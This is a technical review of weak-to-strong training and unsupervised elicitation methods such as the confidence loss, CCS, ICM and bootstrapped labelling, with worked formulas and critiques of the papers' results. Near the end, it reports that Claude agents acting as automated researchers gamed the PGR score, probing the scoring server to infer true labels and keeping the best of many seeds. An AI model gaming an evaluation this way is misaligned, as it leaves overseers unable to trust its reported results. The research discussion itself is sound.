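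| Weak label (probability of yes) | Target if the student is above the threshold | Target if the student is below it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Every target in the middle column is above 0.5, and every target in the last column is below it. So once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5, the weak label on an example cannot by itself change the student's answer, even when the student is wrong. The answer can still change if training on other examples moves the student's prediction on this one across the threshold. The weak label outweighs the student's own prediction only early in training, since with a maximum of 0.75, $\alpha$ passes 0.5 after about 13% of training.

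The loss doesn't require calibrated probabilities from the student, because the threshold is set so that half of each batch of 32 examples falls above it. If post-training had inflated all the student's probabilities without changing their order, the same 16 examples would be above the threshold and the targets would be identical. The accuracy of the targets depends on ranking: the examples whose true answer is yes must score above the others. Even a student that ranks perfectly gets some wrong targets, because a random batch of 32 rarely contains exactly 16 true yeses. On balanced data, this alone would make about 7% of such a student's hardened predictions wrong.

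The loss also does not produce calibrated probabilities. A student that fits the targets in the table will assign its answer a probability of 0.75 where it disagrees with a confident weak supervisor and 1 where the two agree. Its confidence then measures agreement with the supervisor, so anyone who wants to use it as an estimate of accuracy would have to recalibrate it first.

### Where the loss helped

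With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. If the supervisor's accuracy were 60% and the ceiling 90%, that would raise the student's accuracy from about 67.5% to nearly 84%. Overfitting to the benchmarks is unlikely to explain a gain of this size, since Burns and colleagues chose their settings using smaller models and eight of the datasets. The students also agreed with their supervisors less often, mostly because they copied fewer of the supervisors' mistakes, as the method intends.

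The confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and it helped little or did harm when teacher and student were close in size. This may be because a student gains less from overruling a teacher that is nearly as accurate. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If the student would be 85% accurate and the teacher is 70% accurate, they might disagree on 25 questions in 100, with the student right on 20 and the teacher on 5. If the student would only reach 72%, the split might be 12 to 10, so keeping the student's answers over the teacher's would gain almost nothing.

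The confidence loss also failed on datasets where larger models did worse even with true labels. Halving each batch is practical only for classification with a few possible answers, and other techniques gave the best results for chess and reward modelling. AI agents have since found further training methods for the same problem. Burns and colleagues raise a more basic worry about the language tasks. The student had probably read similar questions and answers, written by people, during pretraining, which makes it likely to start on the right side of the threshold. A future model may not have this advantage on questions that no person can answer.

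The same study tried filtering by the teacher's confidence instead, keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the weak supervisor was most confident. This should have removed many errors, because the weak labels were typically well calibrated. But even with good calibration, filtering helped only when the labels were very bad, around 60% accurate, and stopped being useful at 70% to 80%. One likely reason is that weak models are most confident on easy examples. In a separate experiment with true labels, models trained only on easy examples were generally less accurate than models also trained on harder ones.

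*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later reported a much smaller benefit from the confidence loss, a modest improvement in GPT-2 models that learned to pick the more harmless of two replies. The study set $\alpha$ to 0.2 because it used batches of 16 and the researchers wanted to limit the noise that the loss introduces within a batch. This changes the method considerably, because the target now favors the teacher's label whenever the student disagrees with a confident teacher. When the student's prediction is above the threshold, the target is $0.8 f_w + 0.2$, which exceeds 0.5 only if the weak label is already above 0.375. The student and teacher were also much closer in size than in OpenAI's widest comparison, so the result is limited evidence of how the loss performs at full strength.

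Their main proposal relies on the teacher's confidence. They swap the roles of student and teacher in the cross-entropy, which gives

$$-f(x)\log f_w(x) - \bigl(1-f(x)\bigr)\log\bigl(1-f_w(x)\bigr).$$

The slope of this expression with respect to $f$ is minus the teacher's logit margin. A weak label of 0.5 therefore doesn't push the student either way, while a label of 0.99 pushes it more than twice as hard as one of 0.88 (margins of 4.6 and 2). This reversed loss matched or beat the ordinary one in 10 of 12 comparisons among GPT-2 models, and it also did better when combined with the confidence loss. But the teacher's confidence levels matter with this loss, because an overconfident teacher pushes the student hardest where its confidence is least justified. Yao and colleagues warn that their method may amplify extreme noise in the weak labels.

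### Confident errors in the teacher's blind spots

The worst case for any weak-to-strong method is a student that is confidently wrong where its teacher is uncertain. Under the confidence loss, if the weak label is 0.5 and the student's wrong prediction is above the threshold, the target for the wrong answer is 0.875. Training would then reinforce the mistake almost as strongly as if the teacher had confidently given the same wrong answer.

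In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) propose a way to count such cases, though they didn't use the confidence loss. Their weak model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and their strong one Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so both had already had post-training. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from each of two datasets in which people had marked the better or safer reply, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. They trained the weak model on a third of the pairs, used it to relabel another third for training the strong model, and kept the last third, with its human labels, for testing.

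A model's confidence in the reply that people preferred, $a^1$, over the other, $a^2$, is

$$C = \sigma\bigl(\ell(a^1) - \ell(a^2)\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token and $\sigma$ turns a logit into a probability. A score below 0.5 is an error. The study's main measure, which it calls blind-spot deception, is the share of the strong model's errors for which its own score is below 0.25 while the weak model's is between 0.25 and 0.75. A score below 0.25 means that the strong model gives the tokens of the worse reply at least three times the probability, on average, that it gives those of the better one. Nothing in the measure involves an intention to deceive.

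The weak model was trained with either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred replies or RLHF. The strong model was trained with either SFT on the replies the weak model chose or reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), using a reward model fitted to the weak model's choices. Pairing each weak-model method with each strong-model method gave four pipelines.

| Training of weak → strong model | Blind-spot errors, PKU-SafeRLHF | Blind-spot errors, HH-RLHF |
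|---|---|---|
| SFT → SFT | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SFT → RLAIF | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| RLHF → SFT | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| RLHF → RLAIF | 45.7% | 7.3% |

For each weak model and dataset, the strong model trained by reinforcement learning made a larger share of its errors in the blind spots than the one trained by SFT. This would be expected if reinforcement learning makes models more confident, for the reasons given in the section on post-training. The teacher also mattered, since the worst pipeline differed between the datasets. In the RLHF → RLAIF pipeline on HH-RLHF, a further 22.7% of the errors were ones on which both models were confidently wrong, so most of the student's confident errors coincided with its teacher's.

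Osooli and colleagues suggest using the variance of the strong model's confidence as an early warning. This variance had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the share of blind-spot errors across the eight settings, and 0.89 with the most extreme setting excluded. They acknowledge that eight settings are very few, and they estimated the variance from only three repetitions of the relabelling.

A more serious problem is that the strong models were wrong on between 2,339 and 2,802 of the 5,000 test pairs, or 47% to 56%, which is about the error rate of guessing. Either the training failed or the average log-probability of a reply is a poor measure of which reply a model prefers. Either way, the results don't show a strong model that has surpassed its weak supervisor and makes only errors the supervisor can't detect. The tables also conflict with each other. In the worst pipeline, at least 1,361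 test pairs had a strong-model score below 0.3, and at least 462 of those were below 0.1. With a mean near 0.5, this implies a standard deviation of at least 0.14, but the reported figure is 0.117. The measure itself seems worth keeping, since it needs only the two models' scores on a labelled test set, but the rates in the table are weak evidence about how often such errors occur.

### Using weak labels selectively

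The confidence loss mixes the student's answer into the target for every example, even when the student has no relevant knowledge. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) instead choose which model labels each example. They use Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) score, trained on the student's answers to ARC, a set of school science questions with known answers. On the new task, if P(IK) is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of examples that the student represents similarly.

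The experiments used Qwen-14B as the student and either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B as the teacher. SciQ contains science questions, and BoolQ and CosmosQA test reading comprehension.

| PGR by teacher and method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ordinary training | 46% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-2, confidence loss | 61% | −11% | 27% |
| GPT-2, selective | 65% | 15% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B, ordinary training | 45% | 18% | 21% |
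| Qwen-1.8B, confidence loss | 59% | 33% | 21% |
| Qwen-1.8B, selective | 71% | 41% | 45% |

The confidence loss again helped in most cases, though never by as much as in OpenAI's best result. On BoolQ with GPT-2's labels, it left the student at 62.2% accuracy, below its teacher's 64.9%. The loss should work best when the gap between teacher and student is wide, as it was here, and the same student did gain from it on BoolQ when the labels came from Qwen-1.8B. Perhaps GPT-2's less accurate labels had taught the student too little about the task by the time its own predictions took over. The loss would then have reinforced answers on the wrong side of the threshold.

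The selective method had the highest PGR in all six comparisons, but it also used true labels from ARC, which gave it an advantage. Lang and colleagues ran a version with Qwen-1.8B as the teacher in which the student learned P(IK) from ARC but still trained on all the weak labels. That alone raised the PGR from 45% to 64% on SciQ, from 18% to 33% on BoolQ and from 21% to 30% on CosmosQA. A good part of the improvement over ordinary training may therefore come from the extra supervised data rather than choosing between labels.

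Selective training relies more on the confidence signal than the confidence loss does. It fixes the cutoff at 0.8 in advance and applies it to tasks with no true labels, so the student also has to be usually right on the new task when its score is above 0.8. If it isn't, it trains on its own wrong answers at full weight, with nothing from the teacher mixed in. Lang and colleagues don't report calibration on the new tasks, but they do report ranking.

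| Task | AUROC of P(IK) trained on the same task | AUROC of P(IK) trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.921 | 0.893 |
| CosmosQA | 0.880 | 0.799 |
| BoolQ | 0.851 | 0.790 |
| WinoGrande (commonsense) | 0.734 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.693 | 0.477 |

They describe this as decent generalization, which is fair for the first three tasks, on which they tested the full method. WinoGrande and GSM8K were much harder for the student, and on GSM8K the transferred score ranked the student's answers slightly worse than chance. Weak-to-strong training is meant for tasks too hard for the supervisor to label well, so a P(IK) trained on easier questions would have to work on harder ones. In this experiment it lost most of its value on the harder questions, even though GSM8K is grade-school mathematics with known answers.

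## Labels drawn from a model's own consistency

Unlike weak-to-strong training, unsupervised elicitation doesn't need a supervisor. Researchers who use it assume that a pretrained model already represents concepts such as whether a mathematical solution is correct, and they look for the set of labels that fits together best according to the model. Because nobody supplies any answers, nothing from outside corrects the model when it is confidently wrong.

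### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses a model's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an output, rather than the text it writes. CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations for both versions. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". This removes most of the difference due to the last word and should leave the difference between true and false statements.

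They then train a probe, a small classifier that turns an activation into a probability that the statement is true. If $p^+$ is the probability for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ for the "No" version, the loss for one question is

$$L = \bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalizes inconsistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 meets this condition, so the second term penalizes low confidence, adding a loss of 0.25 in that case. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and outputs of 1 and 0 give a loss of zero. The final answer is yes if the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ is above 0.5.

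The loss reaches zero only when the probe is completely certain. Nothing in the loss encourages calibration, and training pushes the probe's probabilities toward 0 or 1 even on questions that have no answer. The loss also doesn't change if $p^+$ and $p^-$ are swapped, so it can't determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues used labels to choose the more accurate assignment, though they also outlined a way to choose without them.

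Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after an adjustment that made the two possible answers equally common, and a probe trained on true labels averaged 83.7%. In another test, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with questions that had been answered wrongly. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. One would hope for this result from a method meant to recover a model's knowledge independently of its output, but the prefix didn't mislead most of the other models, so their results don't test whether CCS can do this.

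The main objection is that many things besides truth are consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Take any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has more than ten words, and let $h$ be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if not. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has a loss of zero. The loss therefore doesn't favor truth over other features, and which one the probe learns depends on which is most prominent in the activations. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it.

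They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and trained probes to classify the reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes learned to identify the added word perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model, Flan-T5, showed a similar pattern, but only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically.

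Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS made much the same predictions as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most. The consistency term may therefore contribute little. CCS works when truth happens to be the most prominent difference between the two versions. This limitation matters because AI agents have now built CCS into their own training pipelines.

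### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a study led from Anthropic, add a stronger requirement. In internal coherence maximization (ICM), the model must be able to predict each label from all the others. For a dataset $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the method looks for labels that maximize

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\bigl(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\bigr) - I(D).$$

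The sum is the mutual predictability. For each example, the researchers put the other labelled examples into the prompt and read off the model's probability for that example's label. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labelled "true", and $\alpha$ is a weight that starts at 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
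2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 can't both be true, and statements 3 and 4 can't both be true either. The probabilities in the table below are invented, and in each row we assume the model gives all four labels the same probability. Each contradiction counts twice because the formula for $I(D)$ includes each pair in both orders.

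| Labels for statements 1–4 | Probability of each label given the others | Mutual predictability | $I(D)$ | $U(D)$ at $\alpha = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −241 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

The labels in the third row mix two standards, so they predict each other badly. The labels in the second row are perfectly consistent but reversed, and they score lower than the first row only because the model already has some grasp of "harmless". The last row scores highest despite its contradictions, because a prompt full of "true" labels makes another "true" very likely and the penalty for contradictions is small next to a weight of 50. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing $U$ alone left many contradictions, so they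 added a separate step to repair them.

Trying every possible set of labels is infeasible, so ICM builds one up gradually. It starts with about eight randomly labelled examples and repeats four steps:

1. Pick an example, which may already have a label.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most likely given the current labels.
3. If this contradicts another label, try the consistent combinations for the two examples and keep the one with the highest $U$.
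4. Keep the change if $U$ has risen. If $U$ has fallen by $d$, keep it anyway with probability $e^{-d/T}$.

The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and, under the published settings, falls to about 1.1 after 2,560 steps. A change that lowers $U$ by 5 therefore has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start and about a 1% chance at that point. The search can correct early mistakes by returning to an example and relabeling it. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on one dataset dropped only moderately.

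ICM compares whole sets of labels, so it doesn't need correct probability levels. It needs the right set to score above the wrong ones.

### How good the labels were

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on base versions of Llama 3.1, using the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter model for three other tasks. The model had to judge whether a solution to a GSM8K problem was correct, whether an answer to a question from TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) was true, which of two replies in the Alpaca dataset was more helpful and harmless, and which of two blog posts a man had written.

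| Test accuracy | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Blog author's gender | – | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% (true labels) |

Models trained on ICM's labels scored within about a point of models trained on true labels on the tasks where true labels existed. On Alpaca they beat models trained on human labels, but each human training label came from one crowd worker, while the test labels were the majority view of four people. The gender task is a better example of supervision beyond human ability, since the human annotators were only about 60% accurate.

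The most ambitious test used the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers labelled 5,000 pairs of replies with a faster version of ICM, in which the most confident prediction in each group of logically related examples determines the labels of the others. One high-confidence error can therefore make the whole group's labels wrong. They trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

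These scores came from another reward model, the one for Claude 4 Opus, so they show that one automated judge rated the two assistants about equally. A direct test of the reward models was less favourable. With 5,000 examples each, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average for Claude 4 Sonnet. On two hard test sets it reached 66% accuracy, while most of the others were close to chance.

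ICM can only bring out concepts that the model already readily uses to make sense of the examples. To show this, Wen and colleagues built a dataset in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because that rule was unrelated to how the model judges poems. They also say that people would still have to check whether the model interprets a principle as intended.

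### Simpler methods with similar results

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the ICM paper, compared ICM with methods that need less compute. The simplest was to put a few examples with random labels into the prompt. This recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt without examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Much of the gap on these benchmarks therefore came from the model not recognizing the task, which a method can fix without finding any correct labels. A stray space at the end of the original ICM prompts may also have made the untrained model look worse than it was.

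In bootstrapped few-shot labelling, the model first labels some examples with no help. Eight of its answers, four "true" and four "false", then serve as examples in the prompt for labelling the next batch, and those labels serve as examples in a longer prompt. With a rule that removes contradictions between rounds, this method recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. Fine-tuning the model on labels made this way recovered 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap for fine-tuning.

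They also tried keeping only the model's most confident answers, 64 "true" and 64 "false" out of 512. On GSM8K and Alpaca, the most confident quarter of the model's unaided answers was only slightly more accurate than the average, so there was little to gain. Selection helped on TruthfulQA in the first round, but over several rounds it was not much better than ordinary bootstrapping.

The comparison also raises doubts about some of the original results. On TruthfulQA, the rule against contradictions used the true labels to decide which answers had to agree. If four wrong answers to a question must all receive the same label, a model that recognizes one of them as wrong can label the other three correctly. ICM's 90.9% on that dataset may be partly due to this leak.

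Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping the search at the peak would require true labels to measure accuracy.

The good results also depended on small training sets of about 2,000 examples. With around 30,000, training on true labels gained roughly another ten percentage points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or fell to 50–55%. The researchers didn't test ICM at that size. They attribute the gap to larger training runs teaching the model something new, which its own labels can't do.

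### Coherence as a substitute for labels

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under a prior, which in practice is a pretrained model:

$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_{n-1}).$$

Unlike ICM's score, this conditions each answer only on the earlier ones, not on all the others. The value $-\chi$ is the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model, so coherent answers are those the model can compress. Bootstrapping approximately optimizes the same quantity.

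A set of answers that takes few bits to describe is less likely to fit the labelled examples by luck. If $N$ is the number of labelled examples, then with probability $1 - \delta$ the gap between a set's accuracy on those examples and its accuracy overall is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With 10,000 labelled examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is about 10 percentage points for answers that take 100 bits and 32 points for answers that take 1,000. By the main theorem, among methods that penalize description length, the guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that produced the true answers. A pretrained model is the natural choice of prior because it has learned from the largest available sample of text.

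The theorem assumes labelled examples, and ICM has none. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that pretraining data takes their place, but their argument for this is heuristic. They also note that the method with the best guarantee may not work best in practice, and they did not compare it with other kinds of regularization.

The condition on the prior is hard to meet because pretrained models learn from human text. Where that text is consistently wrong, the most coherent answers may be wrong too. Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining rules out most coherent falsehoods, but they leave open whether it singles out the truth. Their reply is convincing for conspiracy theories, which conflict with much of the training data, but weaker for mistakes that nearly everyone makes. Those mistakes matter most when people supervise a model that knows more than they do.

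Even with a perfect prior, the most coherent answers may not be the most accurate. In one of their examples, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% are split evenly among the four combinations of mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries. Mayonnaise for both is the most coherent pair of answers, with a probability of 30%, compared with 17.5% for mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. But as a guess about a random person, mayonnaise is right on each question only 30% of the time, while mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries are each right 35% of the time.

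*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict how people in different countries answer opinion surveys, and used mutual predictability as a confidence score to choose which questions should get a human label. For the three countries where ICM had done worst, four such labels raised accuracy, by more than thirty points for Nigeria. Coherence fell at the same time, so the original labels had been more coherent but less accurate. Choosing questions by confidence also worked better than choosing them at random, though the experiment covered only three countries with one random seed.

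### Failures on base models

ICM and bootstrapped labelling normally use a base model, so the damage that post-training does to confidence affects them only indirectly, for example when a developer has access only to a chat model. CCS experiments have used both base and post-trained models. Qiu and colleagues found signs that the choice matters. They used various Qwen3 models to score the coherence of answers from eight other models, then measured how well the scores tracked those eight models' public ratings. As the Qwen3 models got larger, the relationship improved most for base models, less for reasoning models and least for chat models. Eight models is a small sample, and the ratings reflect human preference more than truth.

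*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested these methods on Llama 3.1 base models, which have had no post-training, and still found serious failures. The paper argues that earlier benchmarks were too easy in three respects: truth was the most salient feature, right and wrong examples were about equally common, and every question had an answer.

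They tested CCS, PCA, bootstrapped few-shot labelling, and probes trained on an easy labelled task (comparing the sizes of numbers), hoping the probes would generalize to harder tasks. They left out ICM because bootstrapping produces similarly accurate labels with much less compute. The prompting methods score each statement by the logit margin between a positive and a negative answer.

These methods can pick up on salient features other than truth. In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. When the prompt added that a professor favoured one of them, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

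Features that occur naturally in the data also distorted the labels. When the prompt asked whether political statements from a fact-checking website were factually correct, nearly every method's labels agreed better with whether the statements were left-wing. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many PCA directions, one of the paper's two proposed remedies. But when the task was to find sexually explicit comments, the labels from those ensembles matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. The same was true of every other method except bootstrapping.

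*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had earlier proposed grouping similar activations and normalizing each group separately, so that a distracting feature would stand out less. This method did not appreciably improve results in the test with the professor.

**Imbalanced data.** People who look for rare dangers have mostly harmless examples. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy piece of malware, and trained the methods on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. At 99% and 100%, only the probe trained on the easy task, which never uses this training set, had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. CCS had reached 0.75 with the smaller model when the data were balanced.

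Suppose 100 of 10,000 sequences are malicious and people review them all, starting with the most suspicious. At an AUROC of 0.75, a malicious sequence has, on average, about 2,475 safe ones ahead of it. At 0.87, it still has nearly 1,300.

Imbalanced training data didn't always hurt performance. On GSM8K, CCS and PCA got worse when all the training solutions were correct, as expected. But when all were incorrect, they did at least as well as with balanced data, even though subtracting the averages should have removed the information about truth in both cases.

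**Questions without a well-defined answer.** The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims that are matters of opinion, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political claims scores in between. The paper measures this with

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 V_M}{\tfrac12 V_M + \tfrac12 V_P + \tfrac14(\mu_M - \mu_P)^2},$$

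where $V$ and $\mu$ are the variance and mean of the scores for mathematics ($M$) and politics ($P$). If the mathematical scores are all $+2$ or $-2$ and the political ones all 0, the value is 1. If both groups have the same distribution, it is 0.5.

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, yet none reached a relative confidence of 60%. Even at 60%, the political scores would be 82% as spread out as the mathematical ones if the two means were equal. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the methods were often at least as confident on the political claims as on the mathematics. A user who trusted high scores would therefore often have accepted political opinions as readily as correct mathematics.

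The low values have two causes. Some probes had learned to tell mathematics from politics, which separates the means and lowers the measure without showing confidence in particular political claims. The second cause is more worrying. Bootstrapped labelling ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Each round had used the previous round's opinions as examples, and the labels became consistent even though the political questions had no correct answers. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, and it makes the first cause more likely than it would be in practice.

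The other proposed remedy combined CCS with training on the easy labelled task. Like the ensembles, it sometimes helped, but no method worked reliably on all three problems.

Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed. People need unsupervised elicitation most when they have no true labels and so can't measure its accuracy. For example, a company might use it to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. The company could learn little about whether the detector works from good results on GSM8K, or from high confidence or consistent labels, since the methods produced both when they were wrong. If the detector didn't work, the company might find out only after a catastrophic failure. The researchers therefore recommend testing new methods on datasets that deliberately include the difficulties expected in real use.

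## Training methods found by automated alignment researchers

AI agents have begun to combine weak-to-strong training and unsupervised elicitation into their own methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents try to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR). The agents proposed ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings. Several of their methods depend on the teacher's or the student's confidence, but they use it in different ways.

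### The experiment

The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which is about eight times as large. The main task was to choose the better of two chat replies. The test set included comparisons from datasets that the student hadn't trained on.

Two human researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, unsupervised elicitation, and training the student to write critiques that help the teacher. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

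The researchers gave each agent its own sandbox with the true labels removed. Each agent sent its predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. The researchers also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the work, agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human result.

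The PGR of 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out true labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. They did this for the five test examples on which their predictions were least certain, where a true label was most useful. Anthropic disqualified entries when it caught agents gaming the tasks, but even an honest agent can tune its method to the test set if it can check its score without limit.

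Wen and colleagues give step-by-step descriptions of five of the methods, which have PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93, but not of the one that reached 0.97.

### Rewarding confident and consistent predictions

The method that scored 0.93 starts with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a technique for searching a model's activations for a direction that separates true from false. Each contrast pair consists of the same two replies in both orders. The method trains a CCS probe at every layer of the student and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It then labels one side of the probe "better", choosing the side that agrees with the teacher on most examples.

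Each training example then gets a weight based on the probe's confidence $c_p$ and the teacher's confidence $c_t$:

$$w = \begin{cases}\max(c_p, c_t) & \text{if the probe and the teacher agree,}\\ \varepsilon\,\min(c_p, c_t) & \text{if they disagree,}\end{cases}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Suppose the probe's confidence is 0.95, the teacher's is 0.70 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The weight is 0.95 if they agree and 0.07 if they don't, so the student sees the example about 14 times as often in the first case. It trains for one pass on examples sampled by these weights, with the teacher's soft labels as targets.

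This step mostly leaves out examples on which the probe and the teacher disagree, rather than overruling the teacher as the confidence loss does. Confidence in the more likely of two answers is always between 0.5 and 1, so among examples on which they agree, it can change the weight by at most a factor of two. Inflated confidence would therefore do little damage at this step. Shared mistakes are a bigger risk, because an example that the probe and the teacher both get wrong keeps its full weight.

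The next step relies on confidence much more heavily. An evolution strategy makes small random changes to some of the student's weights, tries each change and its opposite, and moves toward whichever scores better. Let $p$ be the student's probability that reply A is better when A comes first, and $p'$ its probability that B is better when B comes first. The score is the average, over 200 unlabelled training examples, of

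$$\bigl(1 - |p - (1 - p')|\bigr)\,|2p - 1|.$$

The first factor measures whether the student keeps its preference when the replies swap places, and the second measures how certain it is. With $p = 0.9$ and $p' = 0.2$, the score is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. A student that always prefers the first reply has $p = p' = 1$ and scores 0, so the formula penalizes position bias. But a student certain of the wrong reply in both orders scores 1, the same as one certain of the right reply.

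The score has the same weakness that Farquhar and colleagues identified in CCS. A student that always preferred the longer reply, with complete certainty, would get the maximum score. Starting from a student that has already learned from the teacher makes this less likely. The final step, which combines 16 separately trained models after discarding the most extreme predictions, may also make it less likely. The PGR of 0.93 suggests that the student's confident preferences were mostly right on this dataset, but the score would still rise during training on a dataset where they were mostly wrong. As with CCS, training also pushes the probabilities toward 0 and 1 whether or not the student's preferences are correct.

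### Correcting the teacher's labels with Bayes' rule

The EM posterior method, which had a PGR of 0.78, uses confidence to estimate which of the teacher's labels are wrong. It is named after expectation-maximization, a procedure that alternates between estimating hidden quantities (here, the true labels) and refitting a model using those estimates.

The method first prompts the untrained student to choose the better reply, using three prompt templates and both orders of the replies. This gives six logit margins, which the method turns into a prior probability that A is better. It then fits a model of the teacher's errors, which gives the probability that the teacher picks A when A is better and the probability that it picks A when B is better. These probabilities vary between examples according to four features: the teacher's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins differ across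 prompts, and whether the margins favour the reply the teacher chose. The last feature depends on the teacher's label, which the error model is supposed to predict, so the result is not strictly a Bayesian posterior.

Bayes' rule combines the prior with the label. If the teacher picks B,

$$\frac{P(\text{A better} \mid \text{label B})}{P(\text{B better} \mid \text{label B})} = \frac{P(\text{A better})}{P(\text{B better})} \times \frac{P(\text{label B} \mid \text{A better})}{P(\text{label B} \mid \text{B better})}.$$

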